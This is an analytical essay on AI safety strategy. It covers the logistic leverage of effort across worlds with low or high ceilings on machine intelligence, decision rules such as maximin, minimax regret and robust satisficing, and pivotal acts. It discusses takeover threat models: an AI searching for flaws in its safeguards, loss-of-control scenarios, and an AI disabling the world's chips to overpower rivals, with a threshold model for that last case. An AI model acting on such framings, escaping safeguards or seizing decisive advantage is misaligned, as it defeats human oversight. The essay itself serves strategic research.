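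The usual way to estimate leverage comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue about computer security that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. An investor wants a company's trading drones to be secure, but the head of the company takes no interest in security. The investor hopes that good advice could at least raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert she consults replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against and tactful advice improves them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1 against. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%.

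To put this in symbols, let $s$ be the chance of success, so that the odds are $s/(1-s)$. If every unit of effort $E$ multiplies the odds by the same factor, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line and $s$ follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\alpha E)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{ds}{dE} = \alpha\, s(1-s)$$

Here $b$ sets the odds of success before any effort, and $\alpha$ is how far one unit of effort shifts the log-odds. If $\alpha$ is the same in every world, the gain from a little extra effort is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when $s$ is 50%, 0.09 when $s$ is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when $s$ is 1% or 99%. The same small effort achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

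### Applying the curve to the two ceilings

Suppose a planner has 30% credence in a high ceiling, where the chance of success is 1%, and 70% credence in a low ceiling, where it is 90%. Most of the danger is in the high-ceiling world, which contributes 29.7 percentage points to the overall chance of failure, compared with 7 from the low-ceiling world. But effort is worth more in the low-ceiling world, at 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.063, compared with 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.003, in the high-ceiling world. If the stakes are equal, effort in the low-ceiling world is worth about 21 times as much.

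The stakes in the high-ceiling world would have to be more than 21 times larger to reverse this. That break-even point depends heavily on the planner's guesses about success. This table keeps the credence in a high ceiling at 30% and shows how many times larger the stakes there must be for effort in the two worlds to be worth the same.

| Chance of success, high ceiling | Low-ceiling chance 50% | Low-ceiling chance 90% | Low-ceiling chance 99% |
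|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 584 | 210 | 23 |
| 1% | 59 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 2.3 | 0.26 |

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding makes a similar point about the speed of AI progress. He argues that altruists shouldn't concentrate on scenarios of very rapid change just because, as people sometimes say, more is at stake in them. His reasons are that a society could also lock in its values permanently during slow growth, and that the chance of success, and of avoiding accidental harm, may well be higher in slow scenarios. He doesn't claim that slow scenarios deserve priority.

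Nobody has good estimates for the numbers in the table. Yudkowsky has put humanity's chances near zero, while *Success without dignity* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working to prevent one barely grow. The planner's two worlds are also a simplification. If the chance of success falls gradually from 90% to 1% as the ceiling rises, it passes through 50%, where a unit of effort raises it most. A planner with 55% credence in a low ceiling, 20% in a middling one where the chance of success is 50%, and 25% in a high one should value work on the middling case about as much as work on the low one.

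The formula also applies only to small efforts. An effort that multiplied the odds of success by ten would raise the chance from 1% to 9% in the high-ceiling world and from 90% to 99% in the low-ceiling world. Because those gains are nearly equal, planning for a low ceiling would have only about 2.5 times the expected benefit, mainly because the planner thinks that world more likely. At a multiplier of about 30, the expected benefits are equal. At 100, planning for a high ceiling has the larger benefit, because the chance of success there rises to about 50%, while in the low-ceiling world it can rise by only ten points. A government that could act on that scale therefore has much more reason than a lone researcher to plan for a high ceiling.

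### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI safety often plan for the worst case, which seems to conflict with aiming effort at the worlds where it changes the outcome. They do this for several different reasons, only one of which is about how much difference their effort would make.

One reason is that an AI may be searching for a flaw in its safeguards. Even if only one in a million of its possible actions would get past them, it will look for that one, so a safeguard that blocks most of the ways out achieves very little. The proportion of bad outcomes does matter when nothing is searching for them. Training doesn't search for a dangerous AI, so if half of the systems it might produce are safe, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

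Another reason to plan for the hardest case comes from cryptography, where a defence built for that case also works in easier ones. This only helps if the hardest case has a solution. Small risks also add up, for example when a regulator approves many AI systems one at a time, so each risk can be worth preventing even though it is unlikely.

The argument from leverage favours working on worlds where the odds of success are closer to even, because effort is more likely to change the outcome there. It therefore doesn't always favour the worst case. Someone who thinks humanity will probably succeed should work on worlds that are somewhat worse than expected, while someone who thinks humanity will probably fail should work on worlds that are better than expected.

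The argument about a hostile AI is a good guide to designing safeguards for a high-ceiling world, where the AI could find flaws that no person would. But it doesn't help decide how much of the budget should go to that world. If anything, it is a reason to think success there is unlikely, which lowers the leverage of work on it.

### How far to trust the curve

The S-shape is an assumption. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from a different one. He considers one-off problems, such as research questions, whose difficulty we don't know even to within a factor of ten. Suppose the problem takes at least $x$ units of work and at most $y$, and every doubling in between is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The chance of success by the time people have put in $z$ units is then

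$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and one more unit adds $1/(z\ln(y/x))$. If the range runs from a thousand years of work to a billion, it contains about 20 doublings, and each adds 5 percentage points. The first costs a thousand years of work and the last costs 500 million. On this model, an extra year of work does most where people have done least, whether or not success looks likely.

This gives the high-ceiling world much more leverage. If the upper end of the range were a million times higher still, each doubling would add 2.5 points instead of 5, so a vastly harder problem would lose only half its leverage. Cotton-Barratt's model probably fits safety research better than the story of the drone company, whose main problem was its boss. But the model assumes that enough work will eventually succeed, and he notes that some problems turn out to be impossible. A planner who is 90% sure that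 no amount of work would succeed under a high ceiling should divide the leverage there by ten.

The logistic formula also leaves out how many people already work on each problem. If every doubling of the workforce multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, an extra person matters less the more colleagues they have. The low-ceiling world's advantage then disappears if 21 times as many people already work on it. So it can be better to work on a world with worse odds if far fewer people already do.

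Finally, some work is useful in both worlds. If a safeguard designed for a high ceiling works just as well under a low one, it is worth 0.066 at equal stakes, slightly more than the 0.063 from work that helps only in the low-ceiling world. With the numbers above, the safeguard must keep at least 95% of its effectiveness under a low ceiling to be worth more. Training researchers and building organisations could easily meet that standard. A technique that makes AI much slower or more expensive to use probably couldn't, because fewer developers would adopt it.

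### What is left to save

So far, success has meant avoiding catastrophe, but the future can still go badly afterwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two ways of doing good. One is to lower the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The other is to make that future better, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. This is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

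Forethought's analysis is about timelines (how soon AI research becomes fully automated), not ceilings. It compares full automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the probability that a world without an AI takeover would clear each of four further hurdles, given that it had cleared the earlier ones. They multiplied these probabilities to get a rough measure of that future's value.

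| Hurdle (Mia's estimate / Will's estimate) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and different groups strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
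| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which makes the gap with 2035 a little smaller.) By these estimates, the future is worth 29% to 54% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 ones. Lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 one. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well manage the larger reduction, since shorter timelines leave fewer people time to help. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well so quickly. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, where it expects the takeover risk to be lower.

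These estimates are very rough. Mia and Will disagree by more than a factor of three about how likely good enough values would be to prevail, and they say they could easily have put the shortest timeline first if they had done the same exercise on a different day.

The two-part split also applies to ceilings, but the numbers don't. They depend on things like China's share of the chip industry in 2045 and how fast the AI safety field can grow, whereas a high ceiling could matter in 2027 or in 2045. The split favours the low-ceiling world even more strongly for the second kind of work, because improving the future only helps if humanity succeeds. With the credences used earlier, the chance that the ceiling is low and humanity succeeds is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the chance that it is high and humanity succeeds is 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3%. The same improvement is therefore worth 210 times as much in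 the low-ceiling world.

Forethought lowers its estimates for 2027 mainly because rapid progress could let a few people take control. A high ceiling seems to create a similar danger, because whoever controlled an AI that outmatched every institution would not need anyone else's cooperation. So a higher ceiling may raise the stakes less than people assume. If it made the best futures 40 times better but halved the chance of reaching them, the stakes would be only 20 times larger, just short of the 21 needed to reverse the earlier result.

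### When the outcome is largely fixed in advance

An outcome with even odds may still be hard to influence. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaigner who thinks a city bill has a 50% chance of passing. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying could easily make the difference. But if the mayor has already made up her mind and most of the councillors will follow her, lobbying is nearly useless, even though the campaigner still puts the odds at 50% because she doesn't know which side the mayor is on.

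On the logistic curve, this has a simple consequence. If $s$ is the true chance of success and the planner is unsure what it is, the expected gain from a unit of effort is

$$\alpha\left[\bar{s}(1-\bar{s}) - \mathrm{Var}(s)\right]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the planner's average estimate and $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance, a measure of how widely the possible values of $s$ are spread. Uncertainty about the true chance always lowers the expected gain. In the extreme case, where success is either certain or impossible, the gain is zero.

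This can shrink the low-ceiling world's lead considerably. Suppose the 90% chance of success there is a mixture of a 90% probability that things are easy and success is 99% likely, and a 10% probability that they are hard and success is only 9% likely. The average is still 90%, but the expected gain falls from 0.09 to about 0.017, and the lead over the high-ceiling world falls from 21 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The high-ceiling world's 1% chance may also be a mixture. If it combines a 98% probability that success is impossible with a 2% probability that it is 50% likely, the expected gain there also falls by about half, and the lead goes back up to 8 to 1.

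Forethought applied the formula to the chance that humanity, having survived, achieves a mostly great future. Allowing for uncertainty cut the expected gain by about 60%. The cut for survival was smaller, partly because nuclear near-misses are evidence that survival is not guaranteed. We have no comparable experience of AI far above human ability, so the cut for a high-ceiling world could be large. Even so, a factor of two or three is small compared with our uncertainty about everything else in the calculation. The formula also assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally whatever the true chance is, and Forethought warns that the size of this shift differs enormously between problems.

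The level of political will could change it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five scenarios with progressively less will to reduce the risk from AI, and estimates a takeover risk of 7% in the best and 75% in the worst. By $s(1-s)$ alone, effort in the worst scenario would achieve almost three times as much as in the best. But in the worst scenario almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk, so the first job is to create political will. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on the third and fourth scenarios, where at least a small team inside an AI company is working on the problem.

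### Playing to your outs

In the example above, all the leverage in the high-ceiling world comes from the 2% of cases where success is possible. Someone working on that world should therefore plan for those cases and ignore the rest. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safe, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if they will draw one.

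The post responds to an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to maximise the log-odds of survival. This makes sense as a way to stay motivated, since any improvement in the odds counts as progress even when the probability hardly moves. Within a single world, it also ranks actions in the same order as probability does. But it is a bad way to choose between worlds, because doubling the odds counts the same whether they start at one in a million or at even, although it saves far more lives in expectation when they start at even.

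Playing to your outs can easily turn into wishful thinking. A researcher might assume that the ceiling is low, then that companies will cooperate, then that there will be a clear warning before any disaster, because the plan would fail without each of these. A plan that relies on five such assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, has only about a 3% chance of fitting the real world. One commenter on the post recalled Yudkowsky saying that you can make such an assumption "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea. Another objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, whereas a card player knows which cards are left in the deck. People convinced that their plan is the only hope may take risks that ruin better plans they haven't heard of.

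It helps to ask whether an assumption is necessary for any success or only for one particular plan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* draws this distinction, and *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* explains why it matters. Avoiding disaster may require solving several unprecedented problems. If every good future requires AI that people can steer, it is reasonable to plan on having it, even though a plan that assumes all the problems have been solved looks naive. Steerable AI would make several of the other problems easier, so the probabilities of solving them are linked, and multiplying them as if they were independent makes success look less likely than it is.

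By this test, "the ceiling is low" is usually an assumption of the second kind, since success under a high ceiling is hard but perhaps not impossible. A planner with 70% credence in a low ceiling has an obvious reason to work on that case, but a planner with only 5% credence can also have a good reason. If the chance of success is 0.1% under a high ceiling and 90% under a low one, then at 5% credence, effort aimed at the low-ceiling world is worth about 47 times as much at equal stakes. The planner should still believe that the ceiling is probably high, and shouldn't do anything that would be disastrous if it is.

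### Spreading bets across a community

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that the field relies too much on plans that need many conditions to hold. It recommends keeping several independent routes to success open and looking for the ones that need the fewest conditions. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 70% likely, works about 17% of the time. With three such plans that share no conditions, the chance that at least one works is about 42%. Real plans usually share some conditions, such as governments taking the problem seriously, so the improvement would be smaller.

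Individuals should usually specialise in what they do best, given what everyone else is doing, rather than divide their time among all the plans. It takes years to become good at auditing AI systems or negotiating treaties, and one person's work is too small to exhaust the opportunities in any world. Someone unusually good at the mathematics of controlling very capable AI may do more good in the high-ceiling world than the averages suggest.

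The community as a whole is large enough to face diminishing returns, so it should divide its people between the two worlds. Suppose again that each doubling of the workforce multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, and that the chance of success stays roughly fixed at 1% under a high ceiling and 90% under a low one. With 30% credence in a high ceiling and equal stakes, a community of 1,000 people should assign about 955 to the low-ceiling world and 45 to the high-ceiling one. If the stakes are 21 times larger under a high ceiling, it should split them about evenly.

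Getting to that split takes some coordination. If all 1,000 people do the calculation separately and find that the low-ceiling world comes out ahead by 21 to 1, they will all choose it, and nobody will do the most valuable work on the other. A commenter on playing to your outs similarly worried that 100 people each following the advice alone would often work at cross-purposes. Funders can help because they see many projects at once and can pay for the neglected ones. Disagreement about the ceiling also helps, since people with different credences will choose different worlds without being told to.

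## Decision rules for when probabilities cannot be trusted

Researchers who disagree about how high machine intelligence can go can prepare for different possibilities, but a government has to settle on one policy. If its advisers put the chance of a high ceiling anywhere from 5% to 80%, no single expected-value calculation will satisfy them all. Forecasts about AI also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes two large surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. Between the two, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Estimates of how high AI can go are based on even less data.

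Several decision rules need no probabilities at all. They can disagree with one another, and each has faults that matter for AI.

### One choice, four rules

The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. "Hedge" means proceeding while building defences and the means to stop.

| Option | Low-ceiling world | High-ceiling world | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
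| Proceed | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Pause | 60 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Hedge | 90 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain that a decision-maker should first discard dominated options, and that there are then reasonable ways to choose among the rest but no single best one. None of these three options is dominated, because each is better than each of the others in one of the worlds.

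With a credence of $p$ in the high-ceiling world, the expected values are $100-80p$ for proceeding, $60+10p$ for pausing and $90-40p$ for hedging. Proceeding is best below 25%, hedging from 25% to 60%, and pausing above that.

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. Under this rule, pausing is the best option because it never yields less than 60.

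Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases. He suggested looking at regret, which is the gap between what an option yields in a world and what the best option for that world would have yielded. If $w(c,s)$ is the value of option $c$ in world $s$, the minimax regret rule chooses the option that solves

$$\min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\left[\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

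where $d$ runs over all the available options. Proceeding has no regret under a low ceiling but a regret of 50 under a high one, where pausing would have yielded 70 instead of 20. Pausing has a regret of 40 under a low ceiling. Hedging has regrets of 10 and 20, so it wins.

Under robust satisficing, the planner looks for options that do acceptably well across the plausible worlds, even if they are best in none. If the planner sets a floor of 50, both pausing and hedging meet it, and the planner has to choose between them on other grounds.

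### What each rule gets wrong

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option and ignores the rest of the table. It would still select pausing if hedging were worth 9,000 under a low ceiling instead of 90. Now suppose the planner adds a world in which the ceiling is so high that proceeding and pausing are both worth 0 and hedging is worth 1. Maximin would then select hedging because of a one-point difference in a world where every option is nearly worthless.

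Minimax regret handles that case better. When all the options do about equally badly, their regrets are small, so the largest regrets are still 50, 40 and 20. This fits the argument from leverage, which gives little weight to worlds where no choice makes much difference.

But adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose an adviser proposes a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, worth 10 under a low ceiling and 100 under a high one. The ban's largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it, but listing it raises the best available result under a high ceiling from 70 to 100. Hedging's largest regret therefore rises from 20 to 50. Pausing's stays at 40, so the rule now selects pausing, and an adviser who wants a pause could propose the ban just to get that result.

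Minimax regret also depends on how much is at stake in each world. If we multiply all the high-ceiling payoffs by more than two, hedging's largest regret exceeds 40 and the rule selects pausing instead. So a planner who distrusts probabilities still has to compare the stakes. The rule also gives the same answer whether a high ceiling is almost certain or very unlikely. If we give a high ceiling a 1% chance, hedging's expected payoff is almost 10 points lower than proceeding's, which is a large loss to accept for ignoring probabilities.

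Despite these faults, researchers often use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, applies it to 100 possible states of the world. The study measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each state, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Accounting for uncertainty about the models led to faster emissions cuts.

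*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax as the approach that theorists of policy choice use most. They usually average regret over the samples a researcher might draw, so a low maximum regret shows that the research design is good but doesn't guarantee a good recommendation from the sample actually drawn.

The weak point of robust satisficing is that its result depends on where the floor is set. With a floor of 55, only pausing passes, and with a floor of 65, no option does. People who disagree about whether to pause could easily end up arguing about where to set the floor.

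### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a computer-based method of searching for robust options. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND around 2000. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

Robalino and Lempert simulated many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and then each other's later choices. They used the simulation to compare a tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two. They could set some of the model's inputs precisely, such as the amount of carbon in the air before industrialisation, but could give only a plausible range for others. Each combination of inputs was one possible future. There were far too many to run them all, so they used a search algorithm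 to find 1,611 that could represent the rest.

They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied them across these futures, and measured each policy's regret, which showed where a plan would fail. The combination could outperform the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies improved as more people adopted them or users learned about the technologies by trying them.

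The last step was to search the full range of inputs for counterexamples. If analysts find one, they can revise the policies and repeat the whole analysis. A revised plan often includes signposts, observables agreed on in advance that trigger a change of strategy.

An analyst could do the same with hedging, whose value under a high ceiling depends on whether the means to stop AI would work. Suppose hedging is worth 60 if they work and 20, the same as proceeding, if they fail. The table's figure of 50 then corresponds to a 75% chance that they work. Below 75%, hedging is worth less than the floor of 50, and below 25%, minimax regret favours pausing. The analyst might therefore add regular drills in which companies shut down their systems, and get everyone to agree beforehand that a failed drill triggers a pause.

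RDM allows the use of probabilities. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks the standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so people who disagreed about the exact numbers could still agree on the policy. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes such methods can help experts, officials and the public talk to each other again.

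### Why settle for good enough?

It isn't obvious why a planner should look for options that are good enough in many cases when they could look for the one that is best in the most cases. Mogensen and Thorstad liken the two approaches to voting systems.

Suppose a planner scores each option by the share of credences in a high ceiling, from 0% to 100%, at which it has the highest expected value. Proceeding scores 25%, hedging 35% and pausing 40%, so pausing wins. The planner then adds a longer pause, worth 56 under a low ceiling and 71 under a high one, which is the best option at every credence above 80%. The two pauses now score 20% each, so hedging wins, even though the planner has only added another version of the winning policy.

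Approval voting avoids this. Each voter approves every option whose expected value is at least 50. Proceeding gets 62.5% approval, while hedging and both pauses get 100%. Adding the longer pause takes no votes from the shorter one. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a strong reason to prefer "good enough" to "best", because planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed. RDM researchers usually define it as low regret, which brings back the problem with the ban. If the planner accepts any regret up to 40, hedging passes until someone proposes the ban, and then it fails. With a fixed floor of 50, proposing the ban does not affect whether hedging passes. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that regret is a strange measure of catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented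 it, regret in this sense would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

If humanity loses in some worlds whatever it does, though, no option can meet a fixed floor in every world, and a planner who requires that has nothing to choose. It seems better to apply the floor only in worlds where at least one option can reach it. The rule then depends a little on which options are listed, but much less than a standard based on regret does.

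Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. It is too new for anyone to have seen how well it works over the long run, so its support has to come mainly from intuitions about good decisions. They also note that another voting system might be better than approval voting.

### Applications to AI

Work on AI governance has mostly borrowed the general advice to stay flexible. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend acting early and at scale, changing rules as conditions change, and setting risk thresholds that allow for harms that spread from one system to another. They compare AI policy to pandemic lockdowns, which work best when imposed before anyone has complete information, since later intervention may no longer help.

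Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for serious AI scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, as military planners do for possible wars. They also suggest signposts, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular crises. They could post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act.

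In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing decision rules. They assembled 28 crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied three yes-or-no features to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario and ranked the capabilities under several rules.

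Most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that held up, a government could start preparing before settling which rule to use. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use helped in 32%. This exception matters if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high, because a crisis may then leave little time for anything that isn't decisive. The results are very preliminary because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

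None of these works considers different limits on how high machine intelligence can go. Sarma and colleagues focus on when advanced AI will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues vary whether AI has begun improving itself in their loss-of-control scenarios, but this doesn't show how far the improvement goes. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) wants rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier cites OECD scenarios that range from a plateau to faster progress by 2030, but a plateau in 2030 could be temporary, and the limit might still be very high.

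A proper robust decision making (RDM) study of the ceiling on machine intelligence looks feasible. Davidson and Houlden's model of software progress already varies the distance to the ceiling, but it includes no policies to compare. An analyst could add a pause, for example, and vary how long it lasts, how many developers obey it and how much safety research gets done meanwhile. The analyst would have to guess at these numbers, but RDM needs only plausible ranges. The study could then show how high the ceiling has to be before each policy fails.

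### Choosing the worlds brings probabilities back

These rules don't require a planner to assign probabilities to possible worlds, but the planner still has to list those worlds. Leaving one out amounts to treating it as impossible. Dominitz and Manski warn that the choice can change markedly with the set of worlds considered, and that abstract decision theory gives no guidance on choosing the set. If the list is too short, the planner rejects good options by mistake, and if it is too long, the planner keeps considering bad ones.

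Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, but acknowledge that this doesn't make their method neutral, because kinds of scenario that appear more often count for more. They give an example from US emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They also concede that their own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

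One variant of minimax regret, which the climate study also tried, chooses the option with the lowest average regret. With equal weights, this always gives the same answer as expected value with equal probabilities, so it favours hedging in the two-world payoff table. If the planner splits the low-ceiling world into four versions with identical payoffs, only the number of rows in the table changes, but the high-ceiling world now gets only a fifth of the weight and the rule favours proceeding.

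Ordinary minimax regret is immune to that trick, but splitting one world into two can change its verdict. The figure of 50 for hedging under a high ceiling came from a 75% chance that the means to stop AI would work. Someone who rejects probabilities might instead list success and failure as separate worlds. Hedging's regret is 50 in the world where the means fail, which is worse than pausing's maximum of 40, so minimax regret now favours pausing, even if failure is very unlikely. The original verdict in favour of hedging therefore depended on the 75% probability used to calculate its payoff.

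Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry about robust satisficing. To say that an option does well in "most" futures, a planner needs some way to measure how many futures there are, and any such measure looks a lot like a probability. They see a possible reply when the planner is comparing sets of probabilities, because perhaps none of them is uniquely correct. But exactly one future will happen, so a planner who counts futures will find it harder to answer the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door".

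Any list of possible worlds reflects some view of what is plausible, and it seems best for the planner to state that view openly. Genewein and colleagues, for example, think with low confidence that AI is less likely to stall at exactly human level than either to plateau below it or to pass fairly smoothly into weak superintelligence. A planner who agrees should include both of those worlds and be suspicious of a policy that looks good only if AI stops at human level.

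A planner can choose a strategy without knowing the exact probability of a high ceiling. Suppose the planner knows only that it is between 10% and 50%. Anywhere in that range, hedging is at most 6 points behind the best option in expected value, while proceeding can be 10 points behind and pausing 31. Hedging also has the highest worst-case expected value, 70. Advisers who estimate 30% and 50% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should hedge. An adviser who estimates 10% should proceed, so with these payoffs advisers only need to settle whether the probability is above or below 25%.

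## Pivotal acts and the capability margin they need

Hedging suits a planner who doesn't know how high machine intelligence can go. Some people who work on AI safety have instead planned around a pivotal act. This is a single action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that greatly and lastingly lowers the risk that anyone builds a destructive AI. Whoever first builds an AI that is both powerful and safe would use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

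The idea of a pivotal act depends heavily on how high machine intelligence can go, because the developer needs an AI that is much more capable than anyone who might resist and that the developer can still trust.

### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

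Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, while raising it from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04. This helps explain why pivotal acts appeal to people who expect a high ceiling on machine intelligence and poor odds of success. Multiplying the odds by 81 would raise a 1% chance of success to about 45%.

The definition is deliberately strict because people are tempted to stretch the term to cover whatever they already want to work on. Preventing the unemployment that self-driving lorries might cause, for example, doesn't qualify. That unemployment might slow economic growth, which might make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to prevent, but it is only one of many influences on growth, so preventing it would hardly change the odds. Arbital also lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as achievements that aren't pivotal.

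The best-known example of a pivotal act, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), is an AI disabling all the world's specialised chips for training and running other AIs. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and says that every such act he knows of is politically unacceptable. He thinks one is necessary because he expects five more developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

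Arbital also describes an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times human speed, so that a century of work takes less than four days. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they would be working much faster than their competitors.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch separates a result from the way people reach it. He imagines a world with much better computer security and a network of devices that physically shut down any hardware running a rogue AI. If that were enough to make humanity safe, it would be a pivotal outcome. One institution imposing it on everyone else would be a pivotal act, while many states and companies each building part of it would be a pivotal process. Most safety work is more modest than either, since a good research paper or a useful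 law usually has a small effect on something that many other people also influence.

### A threshold model

Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. People can't stop all dangerous AI projects today because their opponents are about as capable as they are. Stopping them would take an AI that can do things its developers couldn't have worked out themselves. He notes that building an AI too weak to be dangerous doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

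To see where the ceiling comes in, suppose we could measure ability on a single scale. Let $D$ be the level the task would need if nobody resisted, $R$ the level of the strongest rival or defender who would resist, and $M$ the margin needed to overcome them. The act then needs an AI of level

$$A = \max(D,\; R + M)$$

which is the larger of the two requirements. The developer can use such an AI only if it is possible to build and safe to rely on. If $C$ is the ceiling and $T$ is the highest level at which developers can trust a system, the act is feasible only if

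$$A \le \min(C,\; T)$$

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row, $D$ is 12 and $M$ is 4.

| Case | Ceiling $C$ | Trust limit $T$ | Opposition $R$ | Level needed $A$ | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 12 | 15 | 10 | 14 | No, nobody can build it |
| High ceiling, little trust | 30 | 12 | 10 | 14 | No, nobody can trust it |
| Narrow band | 30 | 15 | 10 | 14 | Yes, at levels 14 to 15 |
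| Narrow band, after rivals improve | 30 | 15 | 12 | 16 | No, nobody can trust it |

With a low ceiling, nobody can get more than 2 levels ahead of the opposition, and the pivotal act requires a lead of 4. Better alignment wouldn't help, since developers in this row can already trust any AI that could exist. The result follows from the definition of a low-ceiling world, where nobody can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together.

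An act that nobody resists might still work under a low ceiling, unlike a plan to shut down rivals by force, which needs a high one. Running researchers as software, for example, takes very difficult engineering but doesn't require defeating anyone. If $D$ is 12, the best possible AI in the low-ceiling row could barely do it.

If the ceiling is high and there is little trust, a developer could build an AI of level 14, but using it would risk everyone's lives. Yudkowsky expects something like this case. He compares an AI capable of a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown. The developer also can't practise on the real task, because other people would notice the first failed attempt to disable the world's chips.

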